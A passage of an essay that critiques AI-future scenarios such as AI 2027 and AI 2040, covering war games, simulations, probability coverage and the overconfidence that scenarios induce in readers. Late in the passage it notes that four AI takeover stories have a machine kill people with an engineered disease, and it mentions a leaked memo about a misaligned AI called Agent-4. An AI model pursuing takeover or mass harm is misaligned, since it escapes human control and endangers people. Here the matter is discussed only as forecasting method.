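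Those figures would be damaging for a forecast, but a plan can be worth recommending even if it will probably fail, just as a doctor can sensibly tell a patient to stop smoking even though most attempts fail. The fair objections to a plan are that it wouldn't work, that nobody could get it started or that a better one exists. One reader of the announcement raised the second objection, doubting that politicians would share the authors' view of AI by 2028. The same reader also wished there were a version in which the American government takes over the AI companies.

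Unlike a story, a plan can use conditional instructions to cover possible futures without narrating them. If nobody has solved alignment by 2040, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely. If the agreement breaks down, the two countries are supposed to destroy the data centres built since it took effect, so that a new race wouldn't start from a more dangerous position. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* adds that the 90-page document also sketches four other plans, from racing at full speed to halting indefinitely.

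### Playing the future instead of writing it

War games, such as the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*, leave the author with even less control. Different groups can start from the same opening and produce different histories, so the 25 or so exercises generated far more storylines than the AI Futures Project has published as prose.

The exercises also influenced how the team judged its later scenario. In his comments for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo writes that a few months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty felt too fast and too optimistic to him. He took it seriously anyway, because similar things happen quite often in the exercises. That is a reasonable use of a game, since one person's sense of what is plausible may be badly wrong.

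But 25 games are a small sample. If 15 of them ended in a treaty, the rate would be 60 percent with a standard error of about ten percentage points, even if the games were a perfect model of the world. A sample this small can also miss rare events. Something that happens in 3 percent of games has a 47 percent chance of never occurring in 25 (0.97²⁵), and it would take 99 games to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

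The organisers of a game can also change its course. In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. They had a practical reason, since thousands of people were waiting to train, but the official course of events was then one that they preferred. An AI exercise that has to fit into an afternoon faces a milder version of this problem. If little happens in four hours of play, the organisers will be tempted to speed things up next time, which again favours dramatic stories over uneventful ones.

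A computer simulation can run thousands of times. The forecast in *AI 2027* of how fast AI improves after it automates coding came from a model of this sort, so the AI Futures Project could publish a range of results instead of one date. The results differ only in what the programmers allowed to vary, so a model of research speed can produce many dates for superintelligence but no events such as a whistleblower coming forward.

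Neither method produces much to read. A table showing that 60 percent of games ended in a treaty is more informative about probability than any single story, but it doesn't explain why anyone signed. To learn that, a reader needs an account of a particular game, which again follows only one path.

One reader of the scenario about competing companies wanted to combine the approaches in a giant choose-your-own-adventure simulator. The reader pointed out that the future might depend on which real company leads and which come second, third and fourth. Five companies can finish in 120 orders. If the story also has just ten yes-or-no decisions, there are 122,880 versions to write.

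### The other 94 percent

Suppose three detailed scenarios are mutually exclusive and each has a probability of 2 percent, which is generous because every added detail makes a scenario less likely. Together they have a 6 percent chance of including what will happen. That is three times the chance for a single scenario, but it still leaves a 94 percent chance that the set omits the actual outcome.

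Each additional scenario tends to add less coverage, because authors tend to start with the most likely ones. If the first has a probability of 2 percent and each later one is nine-tenths as likely as the one before, ten scenarios cover 13 percent. An endless series would cover only 20 percent (0.02 / 0.1).

A scenario as broad as "governments slow AI down" might have a probability of 20 percent, and five that broad could cover every possible outcome. But they would be categories, and turning one into a story with dates and a committee vote brings the probability back down to 2 percent or less.

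This matters mainly for readers who use a set of scenarios to judge what is likely. They could keep the missing 94 percent in mind, but experiments suggest that scenarios make this harder.

### When every future seems likely

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from political experts, and described his findings in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He also tested whether working through scenarios would improve their judgement, with one exercise on Canada, where Quebec might secede, and another on the future of Japan. Participants judged the probability of a few broad outcomes. They also worked through scenarios that divided those outcomes into more specific ones, and judged the probability of each.

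The possible futures excluded one another and covered every outcome, so their probabilities should have added up to one. After the scenario exercises, the probabilities people assigned added up to well over one. Each story gave people reasons to think it could happen, and they raised its probability without lowering the others enough.

An invented example shows how this works. Before the exercise, an expert gives Canada a 70 percent chance of holding together and a 30 percent chance of breaking up. Afterwards the expert judges four stories:

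| Future | Probability after the exercise |
|---|---|
| Canada holds together under the existing constitution | 50% |
| Canada holds together under a new one | 30% |
| Quebec leaves by agreement | 25% |
| Quebec leaves after a crisis | 20% |
| Total | 125% |

The expert could divide every figure by 1.25 to bring the total back to 100 percent. But the chance of a break-up would then be 36 percent instead of the original 30, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada and has only imagined its future in more detail.

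Tetlock found that the effect was strongest among people he calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his research, but here their open-mindedness seems to have worked against them, because they could see some merit in every story. Hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, more easily dismissed the stories that didn't fit it.

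The experts were wrong because their probabilities add up to a total that can't be right whatever happens. The fact that Canada held together doesn't show their mistake. Quebec voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, so it wasn't foolish to give secession a high probability.

The same thing happens with simpler material. In a study Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and their average answer was 58 percent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73 percent.

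Neither experiment used anything like *AI 2027*, whose readers don't have to give a probability for each ending. Still, someone who reads the race and slowdown endings, the story of the three companies and Plan A may find each about 30 percent likely. Those probabilities add up to 120 percent, even before counting the futures nobody wrote about. Choosing a probability for "something else" before reading the first scenario would probably help.

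### What recurs, and why

Defenders of scenario sets can answer that a set can be useful without probabilities. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five scenarios to help officials test their assumptions and develop policies that work in different futures. If a policy fails in four of five very different scenarios, officials have learned something useful even if none of the five comes true. On this view, readers should look for what recurs across the scenarios.

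A recurring feature is stronger or weaker evidence depending on how the scenarios came about. Suppose someone could draw three futures at random, and all three included a treaty. This would happen 73 percent of the time if 90 percent of futures include treaties, and 12.5 percent of the time if half do. The result would therefore favour the higher figure by almost six to one.

If one person writes all three scenarios and believes that such stories end in treaties, all three will end in treaties whichever figure is right, so the recurrence is no evidence for either figure. If there is instead an 80 percent chance that a shared belief put the treaty into all three scenarios and a 20 percent chance that they were independent, the odds in favour of the higher figure fall from nearly six to one to about 1.15 to one.

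Consensus-1 enforces a bargain between AIs in both endings of *AI 2027* and in the scenario about competing companies, even though the middle of that scenario is very different. The similarity surprised Steven, who says in his notes for the AI Futures Project that he doesn't know whether it comes from "a lack of imagination on my part" or from something real. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld a treaty for the benefit of many nations, but both ran into problems.

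Steven's failed attempts to remove the feature count for a little, because a feature that survives such an effort is more than a habit. There is also the argument that parties who don't trust each other need an enforcer they can both inspect. But Steven took the idea from *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing what happens in his scenario, so it shouldn't count as a third independent discovery. *AI 2040* also has an agreement between America and China, but it includes one because its authors want one, so it isn't evidence that one is likely.

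Separate teams are better, though they are rarely as separate as they look. CFG, a European think tank, consulted its staff and an outside panel of experts on its AI scenarios, and gathered informal feedback from existing projects, including *AI 2027*. This feedback helps catch mistakes, but it makes any later agreement between CFG's scenarios and *AI 2027* less impressive.

The four takeover stories from 2022 to 2025, by Branwen, Clymer, the AI Futures Project, and Yudkowsky and Soares, all use an engineered disease. That might reflect a real weakness in human defences. The writers also belong to a small community that has discussed such diseases for years, and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, had done research at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. A disease is also convenient for a narrator, since it spreads by itself and the machine needs no army. Only evidence about biology, not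 more stories, could decide between these explanations.

Readers sometimes notice an assumption shared by several scenarios more easily than the authors do. In both *AI 2027* and its successor, somebody leaks the memo about Agent-4 to the New York Times, and the public is outraged. A reader of the later scenario thought this greatly overestimated how much people would care, citing polls in which AI ranked among the least important issues. The reader predicted that the memo would be the headline for a day, and then everybody would go back to arguing about something else.
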